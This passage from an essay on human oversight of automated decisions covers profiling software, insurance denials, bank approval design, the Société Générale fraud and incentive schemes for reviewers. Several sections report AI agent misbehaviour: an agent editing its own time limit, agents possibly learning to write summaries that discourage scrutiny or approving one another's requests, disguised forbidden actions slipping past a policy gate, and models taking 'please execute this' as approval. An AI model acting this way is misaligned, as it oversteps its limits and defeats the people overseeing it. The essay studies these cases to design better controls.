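The counsellors were short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews lasted four minutes or less.

Too much trust in the system is a less convincing explanation for why people accepted its results. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The answers came from offices, not individual counsellors, but they suggest that many people accepted results they had little respect for.

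A motivated counsellor could have caught some of the system's errors. One question was about what made it hard for the person to find work, and the 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. A counsellor who was listening would have noticed when the real reason was not on the list, and could have changed the profile if she was willing to justify the change.

She could not have caught errors in the formula, because the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until a court ordered their release in 2016. An internal ministry report had set a target of placing 60 percent of unemployed people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and officials adjusted the formula to get closer to that target. The profiles partly reflected how the ministry wanted to divide its budget, which nobody could have discovered from interview answers, however hard they tried.

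The low override rate also understates the counsellors' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that they used a lot of judgement before the software calculated anything. They decided how to explain a question, whether to ask it and which box best matched the answer. The unemployed person could not see the boxes. For a homeless man, one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions". Some made sure a homeless person was put in the third profile regardless of the scoring.

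The same freedom would have let a counsellor keep people out of programmes because of a grudge, or get them in out of kindness, without using the override. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff did sometimes adjust decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

The ministry defended the system as an objective replacement for the uneven judgements of local staff. It justified secrecy by saying that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their answers. For a similar reason, it told counsellors in its training materials that they could override a profile when someone's attitude did not seem to match his answers. The counsellor's role was therefore to check the unemployed more than the software.

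Financial incentives favoured the same outcome. The reform gave extra funds to job centres with better results, and those centres could share the money among their staff as bonuses. Staff tended to direct help to the people most likely to find work anyway. A counsellor who accepted the third profile for someone with poor prospects might have been rushed, afraid, indifferent or pleased, and the figures would not show which.

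Outsiders eventually stopped the system. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law which data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019.

### Insurance denials signed in bulk

In March 2023 the reporters Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong published an investigation for ProPublica into the American health insurer Cigna. The company used a program called PXDX to check whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones it accepted for the diagnosis. If they weren't, a company doctor could sign a denial without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.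 A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit fifty denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX sped up payment for routine claims, that the program was simple code-matching software that did not use AI, and that nobody lost care because the review happened after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Policyholders sued the company in California in July 2023.

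Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors did not examine these cases one by one. Cigna's reply is mostly about whether they needed to. Opening the file adds little if a mismatch between two codes is a good enough reason to refuse payment. But if the rules require a doctor's judgement on each patient, the doctors signed off on reviews they had not done.

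The speed alone does not show whether the company expected that pace or the doctors chose it. A doctor who cared about the patients could have opened the files and would presumably have found some wrong denials, but she would have had to work far more slowly. If the company expected the faster pace, as management did with the debt notices in Robodebt, disciplining the doctors would leave the cause in place. The reporters also found a company estimate that only about 5 percent of patients would appeal, so neither the doctors nor the company would have heard about most mistakes.

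### People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes a goal from its user, makes a plan and carries it out by running code, editing files or using other software. Many agents ask for permission before certain steps, so the user becomes a reviewer. Two works from 2026 examine what reviewing demands of people.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology lab, where scientists were testing how well AI agents did ordinary lab work. One task was to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent's figures fell within the allowed margin of error, and the scientists at first counted the run as a success.

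When the scientists went through the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so they would have missed the mistake if they had checked only the result, even though they were experts who wanted to find mistakes.

Checking the steps can take far longer than checking the result. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents answered a quiz question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The answer was the names of two cities, but the agents had exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at a normal speed. A user who approves the answer without reading the messages may be lazy, or she may have reasonably decided that she has more useful things to do.

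Passi and Singh use such cases to argue that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. They want developers and deployers to provide these instead of leaving the user to take the blame. Their list overlaps with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues asked for, but it includes no requirement like fitting intentions.

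In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users also lose skills they no longer practise. Some experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to write summaries that discourage scrutiny.

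This is a position paper, so its evidence comes from other people's research on automation, users' reports about themselves and early studies of AI use. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The fieldwork by Passi and Singh produced detailed cases but cannot show how often people approve a harmful action. Samir Passi is an author of both works, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between works with no author in common. Neither work compares people who were trying to catch errors with people who were not.

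If fatigue matters as much as Mitchell and colleagues think, the comparison with a motivated reviewer needs to account for it. Someone who is fresh and keen may spot a problem that the same person would miss at the two-hundredth request of the day, so the bank should test its volunteers after they have worked through a similar queue.

Agents also create a conflict of interest, because the person who approves a step usually wants the task finished. Passi and Singh describe an agent built by the company Sakana AI to automate scientific research. When its experiments exceeded the researchers' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A user waiting for results might well have agreed gladly. An analyst at the bank might let an agent open customer records it doesn't strictly need, because she can then leave work on time while the customers bear the risk. Mitchell and colleagues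 recommend that nobody oversee an output whose approval benefits them, but this is hard to arrange when the agent is meant to help the person using it.

### Warning signs and what they can prove

An organisation can look for signs that its reviewers have stopped reviewing. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree with the system less and less, and, in what they present as a new idea, whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. The organisation should also compare outcomes between groups of applicants, because the other measures can miss prejudice altogether.

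| Sign | Innocent explanation | How a reviewer who means harm could look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Little time per case | Experience, simple files or a queue that the manager set | Leaves each file open for a while |
| Few overrides | The software is usually right, or overriding leads to trouble | Overrides a few harmless cases |
| Few requests for evidence | The file already contains what she needs | Asks for papers that she doesn't intend to read |
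| Worse outcomes for one group | She was given harder cases, or it happened by chance | Mixes in some refusals from other groups |

Time per case is most informative when it is very short. The bank can work out the least time a careful person would need to read a file, and a review shorter than that means nobody read it carefully. Above that minimum, the measure quickly becomes less useful, because an officer who spends five minutes on a file may be studying it or doing something else.

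A reviewer's override rate does not by itself show how many errors she catches. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she mistakenly overturns. Her override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*. If 2 percent of the outputs are wrong and she corrects all of them and overturns no correct outputs, the rate is 2 percent. If 10 percent are wrong, and she corrects a tenth of them and overturns about 1.1 percent of the correct outputs, the rate is again about 2 percent, but she has let nine errors in ten through. A bank that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can't tell from the override rate which situation it is in.

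A high override rate is not reassuring either. Neither the Polish counsellors, who almost never overrode the software, nor the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who overrode it very often, did much to prevent unfair results.

A reviewer can discriminate by asking for evidence. A loan officer who keeps asking applicants with foreign names for one more document may look thorough, but some of those applicants will give up. To detect this, the bank would have to check whom she asks and what she does with the documents they send.

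Differences in refusal rates between groups are the most direct sign of prejudice, but they can have other causes. If one branch's officer sees poorer applicants than her colleagues do, her refusal rates will differ from theirs for that reason alone. Assigning files at random removes this problem but not the effect of chance. If the bank tests a hundred unbiased officers and flags any result that would occur by luck one time in twenty, it should expect to flag about five of them. Even a real difference can come from a prejudice that the officer doesn't know she has.

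The measures also change the behaviour they are supposed to track. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will adjust their work to score well once they know what is measured. If the bank penalises officers for spending less than three minutes on a file, many reviews will last just long enough to avoid the penalty.

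It is therefore better to treat a warning sign as a reason to investigate. One way is to change a single condition and see what happens. If the bank halves the officer's queue and she starts to find more errors, she was probably short of time. If she finishes by noon and still misses them, she may not know what to look for. To find out, her manager can show her one of the files and ask what is wrong with it. (The bank can do this more systematically with planted errors.) If she sees the mistake at once, she had the skill and the time and didn't use them. She may have wanted the applicant refused, but she may also have been bored.

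## Requiring more than one person to approve

The bank may never find out why its officer let an error through, but it can arrange the work so that one person's bad reasons are not enough to cause harm. Banks already do this with money. The clerk who requests a payment usually cannot release it. Separation of duties divides a task so that no one person can request, approve, carry out and record the same action. Dual approval is a narrower rule that two people must agree before the action goes ahead.

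### Four roles in one change

Suppose the head of lending wants to raise the cut-off score from 600 to 640. She files a request with the new score, the branches it covers and her reasons. An approver in the risk department works out which of last year's applicants the new score would have excluded, then approves or refuses the request. If he approves it, an engineer enters the score in the software. The request, the approval and the score entered are recorded in a log that none of the three controls.

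If the head of lending could approve her own request, she could choose whatever score helped her bonus. If the approver could also enter the score, he could approve 640 and enter 680. An engineer who also kept the log could enter 680 and record 640. When different people hold these roles, the engineer can still enter 680, but anyone who compares the approval with the log will see that they differ.

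The rule constrains only the action that needs approval. If every loan needs two signatures, a loan officer who takes bribes can no longer approve a friend's application alone. But a bigoted officer can now block a loan that her colleague would have granted. To constrain her, the bank would have to require a second signature on refusals, or on any decision that departs from the software's ranking. The latter would constrain both officers, but it would also make agreeing with the software the easy option, as it was for the Polish counsellors who had to justify every change.

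### The two-person rule for biometric matches

The AI Act contains one rule of this kind, in Article 14(5). It covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. In the final text published by the Council of the EU, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log who they were.

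Recital 73 makes this requirement easier to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate checks automatically. So a security guard who runs a search could ask the colleague at the next desk to confirm the match, and the article does not prohibit him from choosing a colleague who always agrees.

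The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption may remove the second person's check where a mistake would do the most harm.

Laux notes that the Act does not explain why two overseers are better than one for biometrics in particular, and that the recital says only that an incorrect match has significant consequences. He suggests reading the rule as a guard against bad incentives, since a person who wants a false match now needs someone else to confirm it. He thinks the rule does little to improve judgement, because a group of two is almost always too small to gain much from pooling its members' opinions, and he would add a third overseer if that were the aim.

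### What a second approver adds

Requiring a second approver stops more bad requests but also blocks more good ones. Suppose each approver wrongly approves 10 percent of bad requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of good ones. If two approvers make their mistakes independently, both will approve only 1 percent of bad requests (0.1 × 0.1). But both will approve only 90.25 percent of good requests (0.95 × 0.95), so the share of good requests blocked rises from 5 percent to 9.75 percent.

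Compared with a single approver, requiring two people to agree reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. Letting either of them approve alone has the opposite effect. Requiring two of three people to agree reduces both kinds of error.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests blocked | Bad requests approved if one approver is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% | 100% |
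| Both of two | 1% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Either of two | 19% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | about 0.7% | 19% |

The last column assumes that the corrupt approver approves every bad request. The strict pair does better than the group of three in this case, because a corrupt member of the three needs only one of two colleagues to be careless. A designer should therefore prefer two of two if the main worry is bribery, and two of three if it is honest mistakes. The third approver adds little work, since the bank needs him only when the first two disagree, which happens for 9.5 percent of good requests at these error rates.

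The value of a second signature also depends on how rare bad requests are. Suppose 100 requests in 10,000 are bad. A single approver lets 10 of them through and blocks 495 good requests, while two approvers let one through and block 965. With the second approver, the bank stops nine more bad requests but also blocks 470 more good ones, or about 52 for each bad one. That seems worthwhile for changes to the cut-off score but not for small overdrafts.

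All of this assumes that the approvers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for two colleagues who read the same file. If each approves a bad request with probability *p* and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both approve it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 10 percent each and a correlation of 0.5, two approvers let through 5.5 percent of bad requests instead of 1 percent. The second approver then catches only 45 percent of the bad requests that the first one missed.

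The requester's freedom to choose her approvers matters even more. Suppose each approver would refuse a bad request nine times out of ten. If she needs one signature and may ask ten approvers in turn until somebody agrees, the request succeeds about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If she needs two signatures from the same ten people, it still succeeds about 26 percent of the time. The bank therefore has to assign the approvers itself, preferably at random, and attach any refusal to the request so that she cannot hide it and start again. An approver who can see an earlier refusal will be less independent, but he will tend to err on the side of caution.

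### Separating the roles around an AI agent

AI agents make it harder to tell who is doing what. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who asks for a task, the software that chooses an action, the program that holds the passwords and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. This arrangement can be mistaken for separation of duties. If an analyst at the bank asks an agent to export customer records, and the agent uses its own broad permissions, nobody has checked the analyst, even though several components took part. The agent may even have let her export records that she isn't authorized to export, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

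*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a design that separates the agent from the computer it controls. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, a program with 17 written rules, allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a human for approval. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the records. The agent cannot alter the gate, the rules or the records.

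Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 54 harmless tasks and 117 workable ways of disguising a forbidden action, such as writing a file's location in an unusual form. With no gate, 98.3 percent of the disguised actions succeeded. A simple gate that checked the text of commands cut this to 43.6 percent, and the full set of roles cut it to 30.8 percent. It fell to 7.7 percent only when Jing added a sandbox, an operating system feature that limits where a program can write or delete files.

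The sandbox confines the agent and has nothing to do with who approves what. It is fair to credit the roles and rules together with the fall from 98.3 to 30.8 percent, but not with the rest. Even that fall is hard to attribute to individual changes, because the full version differed from the simple gate in several ways at once.

The design also blocked six of the 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1 percent. The gate refused none of them, but the sandbox confined the agent to a smaller area than the gate's rules allowed, so a task could be approved and then fail. Matching the sandbox's limits more closely to the gate's rules might let some of these tasks succeed without weakening the approval rules.

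The tests exposed two faults that would matter just as much with human approvers. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action without checking the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. Jing made the executor compare the exact contents with what the gate had approved, and the share of tampering attempts blocked rose from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. An early version also let an agent reuse an old approval. In the bank, the approval for a cut-off of 640 should cover only that number and expire once the engineer has entered it.

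These figures need some caution because Jing's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. In a partial check with the real sandbox, five of 66 usable attacks (7.6 percent) took effect. This supports the model less than the similar percentages suggest, because the model had predicted only 3 percent for those 66 attacks, and none of the five attacks it predicted would succeed overall was among the five that did.

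No second person took part in the experiment either. Jing assumed that an agent might approve its own request, so when the gate required human approval, Jing counted the action as carried out. This assumption is useful to a designer who can't rely on good intentions, because the results show how much protection remains if the human approves everything. The experiment didn't measure how much a careful human would add, and Jing didn't study agents that collude with one another.

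Telling a model to ask first worked badly. Jing gave three commercial models a written instruction to seek explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they still let through 78.1 percent of the openly dangerous operations, counted the same way. One model treated the words "please execute this" as sufficient approval.

### Two people for access to model weights

Some developers require dual approval before their own staff can access a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot take the copy back, so checking afterwards is of little use.

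Anthropic argued for two-party control in a 2023 post, "Frontier Model Security". It proposed that nobody should have permanent access to the most critical systems, and that an employee who needs access should ask a colleague for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to the storage for its research models' weights requires approval from more than one party. When Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 controls.

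Anthropic put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of that standard, and defined them as people who had access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. These are the people whose requests a second employee would approve. Anthropic evidently thought a second approval was worth requiring, but it did not promise that the standard would stop a determined member of this group.

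Approving someone's access to a system also doesn't control what they do inside it. An engineer might get access to fix a fault and then start copying the model's weights. Anthropic's 2025 announcement described limits on how fast data can leave the systems where weights are stored, which would slow down a thief whose request had looked legitimate. In their announcements, the companies describe their own arrangements but don't disclose how often approvers refuse requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether approvers check requests carefully or just click "yes".

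### The Société Générale fraud

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised trades by one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. The bank had separated its duties. Kerviel's department traded, an operations division processed and checked the trades, a finance division produced the accounts, and a risk division monitored trading limits.

Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the summary report of the bank's internal inspectors, describes how he got past them. His bets on stock-market indices reached €49 billion that January, and he entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction so that the bank's systems showed little risk. For the fictitious trades, he chose types that nobody would confirm for some time, and he cancelled each trade before anyone did. The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this type.

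Investigators found few cases in which the staff who ran the checks had broken the procedures. When an anomaly appeared, the staff asked Kerviel about it, and he gave them an explanation, sometimes with a forged email. Often he cancelled or changed the trade, and the anomaly disappeared. One employee later admitted that she had not understood his explanation. No procedure required anyone to review cancelled trades as a group, though such a review would probably have exposed him.

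The software also did not fully enforce the division of roles. Normally only trading assistants recorded the provisions that adjusted a trader's reported earnings, but traders could record them too. The bank checked these entries only at the end of each month, so Kerviel used them to hide his profits during the month.

Kerviel's assistant was supposed to carry out the first checks on him, and worked for the operations division rather than reporting to Kerviel or his managers. Yet the inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. They considered this a sign of collusion, but they could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation and left the matter to the courts. A Paris court convicted Kerviel, the only defendant, in 2010.

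Whether the assistant was an accomplice or only did as he was told, his part in the fraud made Kerviel's story more believable. In July 2007 another team in operations asked the assistant about a discrepancy. He asked Kerviel and passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged, so the other team received the trader's own account from what seemed to be an independent division.

The fraud came to light because the false trades distorted a calculation of how much capital the bank needed. The first alert came on 7 January 2008, and for well over a week staff in several departments exchanged messages about how to treat the trades in the accounts. On 18 January a manager suggested phoning the outside firm that Kerviel had named as the other party. That call, planned for the following day, revealed that the trade did not exist, which staff had not learned from their questions to Kerviel.

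The inspectors worked for the bank, which had an interest in blaming one clever trader. According to the French news site Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew what he was doing, which they denied. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers found that the bank's resources for control did not match the amount of trading, according to *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, a trade-press article from 2008. A French government inquiry found that the bank had received a warning about its controls the year before, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*. If Kerviel was right about his superiors, the separation of roles gave even less protection than the inspectors thought.

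### Collusion

Separation of duties protects against people who mean harm mainly because a dishonest requester who needs an independent approver has to find an accomplice, and everyone she approaches may report her. It protects much less if she works with the same approver every day, because she can find out slowly and safely what he would go along with. Kerviel's assistant, for example, was assigned specifically to his activity.

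Assigning approvers at random makes collusion harder. Suppose one of ten possible approvers is the requester's accomplice. If she can choose her approver, she gets his signature every time. If the bank draws one approver at random, she gets it one time in ten. If the bank draws two, he is among them one time in five, and she still has to deceive the other. She could withdraw the request and resubmit it until he is drawn, so the bank has to notice when someone withdraws a request right after seeing who will review it.

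Small teams may not have ten people who understand the request. A bank with two specialists in credit scoring can either pair them permanently or bring in someone who knows less, and neither option is very good. An outsider at least makes collusion harder, though he will add little judgement.

AI agents could make collusion easy. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents may be able to approve their own requests by sending them through one another. If the bank's analyst controls both the agent that requests an export and the agent that approves it, she needs no accomplice.

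### Approvers who rely on each other

Two honest people can fail together without colluding if each leaves the checking to the other, as Gaube and colleagues warned. They may also both trust the same machine. In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to flag, and just as likely to follow the system when it was wrong and other instruments contradicted it. The task was not an approval procedure, but the result suggests that the errors of two people reviewing the same AI output could be highly correlated.

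The bank can lower that correlation by changing what the two approvers see. Each should decide before learning what the other decided, which is one sensible reading of "separately" in Article 14(5). One of them could read the application without the software's ranking. An approver with a question should ask someone other than the requester where he can, as Kerviel's bank eventually did when it contacted his supposed trading partner. These steps take time, and an approver who is saving effort will skip any that the system doesn't enforce.

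### A shared superior

A second approver may add little protection if both approvers report to the same manager, even if they are careful and honest with each other. If the head of lending sets both their bonuses and asks to raise the cut-off score, both know what she wants, and they will make almost all the same mistakes. If one approver alone lets through 10 percent of bad requests, the two together will let through nearly 10 percent.

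The approver in the risk department should answer to someone whom the head of lending cannot promote or dismiss, following Madison's principle of separate appointments and pay. Both lines of management still report to the chief executive. If he wants the higher score for bad reasons, a second approval from inside the bank will probably only delay it.

### Emergency exceptions

Any approval rule needs an exception for emergencies, because sometimes the approver is asleep while harm is occurring. Computer systems often provide this through "break-glass" access, which lets one person act alone on condition that the system records the action and somebody reviews it later.

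But the exception is also the easiest route on an ordinary day. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital record system in 2006 and found that staff used the exception too often for it to be exceptional. The reasons they gave were often standard phrases, and the log was too large for anyone to realistically search for misuse. Most of these staff were presumably trying to treat patients, but someone who opened a neighbour's record out of curiosity would have looked the same in the log.

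At Société Générale, the exception arose without anyone deciding to let a trader approve his own figures. Kerviel's direct manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank left the post empty for two and a half months without deciding who else should approve them. The desk's most senior trader formally signed off most of the monthly results without any effective control, and Kerviel himself validated the March results for his main area of activity. By the end of that month, he had a hidden position of about €5.5 billion.

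A requester with bad intentions will use whichever route is weakest. If an emergency request needs one signature and an ordinary one needs two, she will claim an emergency, and the 1 percent figure for two approvers will apply only to requests she didn't disguise as emergencies. So emergency access should expire automatically after a few hours, and someone outside the team should examine every use while people still remember the reason for it. If there are too many uses to examine, the bank probably has too few approvers for its ordinary work, and it should fix that before blaming the people who used the emergency route.

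## Testing and paying reviewers so that careless approval does not pay

An approval rule can require a loan officer to sign a file, but it can't make her read it. The bank sees only her decision and sometimes, months later, the outcome, not how carefully she read the file. It can pay her for decisions that turn out right, but if she is self-interested, this motivates her less and less as the software improves.

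### Why checking pays less as the software improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 as the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI seldom fails, a reviewer spends nearly all her effort on outputs that were already right, so her employer has to pay more and more to keep her attention. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research, a rational manager might delay better software, or drop the human check and accept some failures. He might even prefer less reliable software because it keeps people engaged.

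*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies the problem in a more general model. The software gives a wrong output with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* from 0 (accepting the output without looking) to 1 (checking as carefully as possible). If the output is wrong, she notices and corrects it with probability *q*(*e*). The cost of her effort in time and tedium is *c*(*e*), measured in the same units as her pay. The final output is wrong only if the software errs and she misses the error, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

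Suppose the bank pays her *R* units for each correct output. If she cares only about pay and effort, she chooses the *e* that maximises

*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*))] − *c*(*e*).

A little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate *Rpq*′(*e*) and her cost at the rate *c*′(*e*), where the prime means the rate of change. She stops adding effort when *Rpq*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*). The left side falls as *p* falls, because effort earns her something only when the software is wrong.

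The simplest version has *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, which makes her best effort *Rp*, up to the maximum of 1. If the bank pays 10 units per correct output and keeps improving its software, this happens:

| Software's error rate | Officer's effort | Errors that get through, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 250 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | about 10 |

Halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent increases the total number of errors left after review, because the officer also halves her effort. As the error rate falls further, the total falls again, although by then she is hardly checking. A bank might accept this if it cares only about the number of errors, but it should be less satisfied if the remaining errors are serious or mostly affect the same group of applicants.

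There is some evidence that people behave this way. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so they weren't simply copying the AI.

### Two limits on paying for accuracy

Suppose the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the bank wants an effort of 0.5, which would catch half the errors. The bank has to pay 0.5/0.01 = 50 units per correct output. Since 99.5 percent of the final outputs are correct, it pays an average of 49.75 units per case for effort that costs the officer 0.125. She would still collect 49.5 if she never looked at a file, so almost all the money rewards her for the software's accuracy.

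Yin and colleagues prove that the problem also arises with other numbers. For both of their results, they assume that full effort catches every error, that the reviewer's pay never falls below zero, and that each bit of extra effort is at least as burdensome for her as the last and helps no more than the last.

The first result assumes that pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs and that the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payout. To keep her effort above a given level, her expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the software's error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort level. If the software makes a tenth as many errors, the minimum pay is ten times as high. Checking a random sample of her real cases doesn't help, because the software was probably right in those cases too.

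The second result covers any pay rule based on accuracy, including a bonus for reaching a target or for agreeing with other reviewers, provided that getting one more output right never lowers the reviewer's pay. It also allows for a reviewer who dislikes risk. Her expected pay must be at least *μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*p*)), where *μ* gives the value she places on an amount of money and *μ*⁻¹ is its inverse. For a risk-neutral reviewer, this minimum is *C* log(1/*p*), which still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, but much more slowly than 1/*p*. When the error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the logarithm doubles, while 1/*p* grows a hundredfold.

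The proof of the second result assumes that the same pay rule must sustain effort at every possible error rate. A bank that knows *p* and rewrites the rule for each new version of the software might be able to pay less than this bound.

The assumption that pay can't be negative also matters a lot. If the bank could fine the officer 50 units for each wrong output, instead of paying her 50 for each right one, she would have the same incentive to make an effort of 0.5, and her fines would average only 0.25 units per case. Few people would accept a job on those terms, though the threat of dismissal works a little like a large fine.

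To apply even an affordable fine or reward, the bank would need to know which outputs were wrong, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Planting errors and paying for each one caught

When the bank plants an error in a case, it already knows the right answer. Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which each case has a probability *ρ* of being planted, meaning that the reviewer sees a deliberately wrong output. She earns a bonus *b* for each planted error she corrects, and no other bonus. She knows *ρ* and *b*, but she has to choose her effort before she knows whether a case is planted.

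Her expected gain from a case is now *ρμ*(*b*)*q*(*e*) − *c*(*e*), if no bonus is worth zero to her. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the condition for her best effort:

*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The reviewer's reward for effort now depends on how often the bank plants errors, which the bank can choose, and no longer on the software's error rate. Because she can't tell planted cases from real ones, she puts the same effort into both.

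With the same simple functions, a risk-neutral officer's best effort is *ρb*, the share of cases with planted errors times the bonus for catching one. If the bank plants errors in 5 percent of cases and pays a bonus of 10, she chooses an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She then catches half of the planted errors, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 units per case. Paying for accuracy took 49.75 units to get the same effort.

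Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make the planted cases. The bank can change correct outputs into wrong ones, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes that look artificial. Or it can reuse real mistakes that somebody has already corrected, such as refusals that the bank reversed after an appeal. These look real because the software made them, but the supply is limited and includes only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has noticed.

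The simple scheme has a loophole if the officer can only approve or refuse. In the model, a reviewer never overturns a correct output. A real officer could overturn every ranking without reading anything and collect the bonus on every planted error, for an average of 0.5 units per case. The officer who makes an effort of 0.5 gains only 0.125 after the cost of her effort. To close the loophole, the bank could include as many cases it knows to be right as planted errors, and deduct 10 units for each one she overturns. Overturning everything would then earn nothing on average.

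Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations, using reviewers programmed to respond to the bonus instead of real people. The task was to label data for statistical estimates. For the same precision, the scheme needed about 80 percent less money than three other methods on opinion-survey data and about 70 percent less on protein data. It still did better than the others when the simulated reviewers valued the bonus at only a quarter to three quarters of what the designer had assumed. In simulation, therefore, the scheme can work despite some wrong guesses about what motivates reviewers.

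An employer could instead pay reviewers for checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a reward that rises with how much a worker verifies the AI's output. In the model, the reward narrows the range of workers whose reliance on the AI lowers quality, though its effect depends on their ability. But the employer must be able to observe how much workers verify, and the time an officer spends on a file is a poor measure of that.

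### Costs that the example leaves out

The bonus of 0.25 per case does not include the cost of building planted cases or paying the officer to review them. Suppose she reviews 10,000 cases, 500 of them planted, and earns 2,500 units in bonuses for catching 250 of the planted ones. If each planted case costs 4 units to build and 1 unit in ordinary wages to review, the bank spends another 2,500 units, which doubles the total cost to 0.50 per case.

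This still costs about a hundredth as much as paying 49.75 per case, but no sensible bank would have paid that much anyway. A more useful measure is what the bank pays for each real error the officer catches. At an error rate of 1 percent, the 9,500 real cases contain 95 errors and she catches about 47 of them, so the bank's 5,000 units come to roughly 105 per error caught. If the software errs one time in a thousand, she catches about five, at more than 1,000 units each. Planted errors keep the cost of her effort from rising as the software improves, but the cost of each real error she catches still rises in proportion to 1/*p*. Whether the review is worth paying for depends on how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

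The bank could save money by planting fewer errors and paying a larger bonus for each. Planting them in 1 percent of cases with a bonus of 50 keeps *ρb* the same, and the bank has to build only a fifth as many cases. But an officer who dislikes risk will value a bonus of 50 at less than five bonuses of 10, and the bank would learn much less about how well each officer checks.

The planted cases also mustn't do any harm. If the officer misses a planted refusal, the system has to stop the letter from going out. If the bank has altered the output on a real application, somebody needs to review it again while the applicant waits. Invented applicants and copies of closed files avoid this, provided the officer doesn't recognise them.

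### False threats in airport X-ray scans

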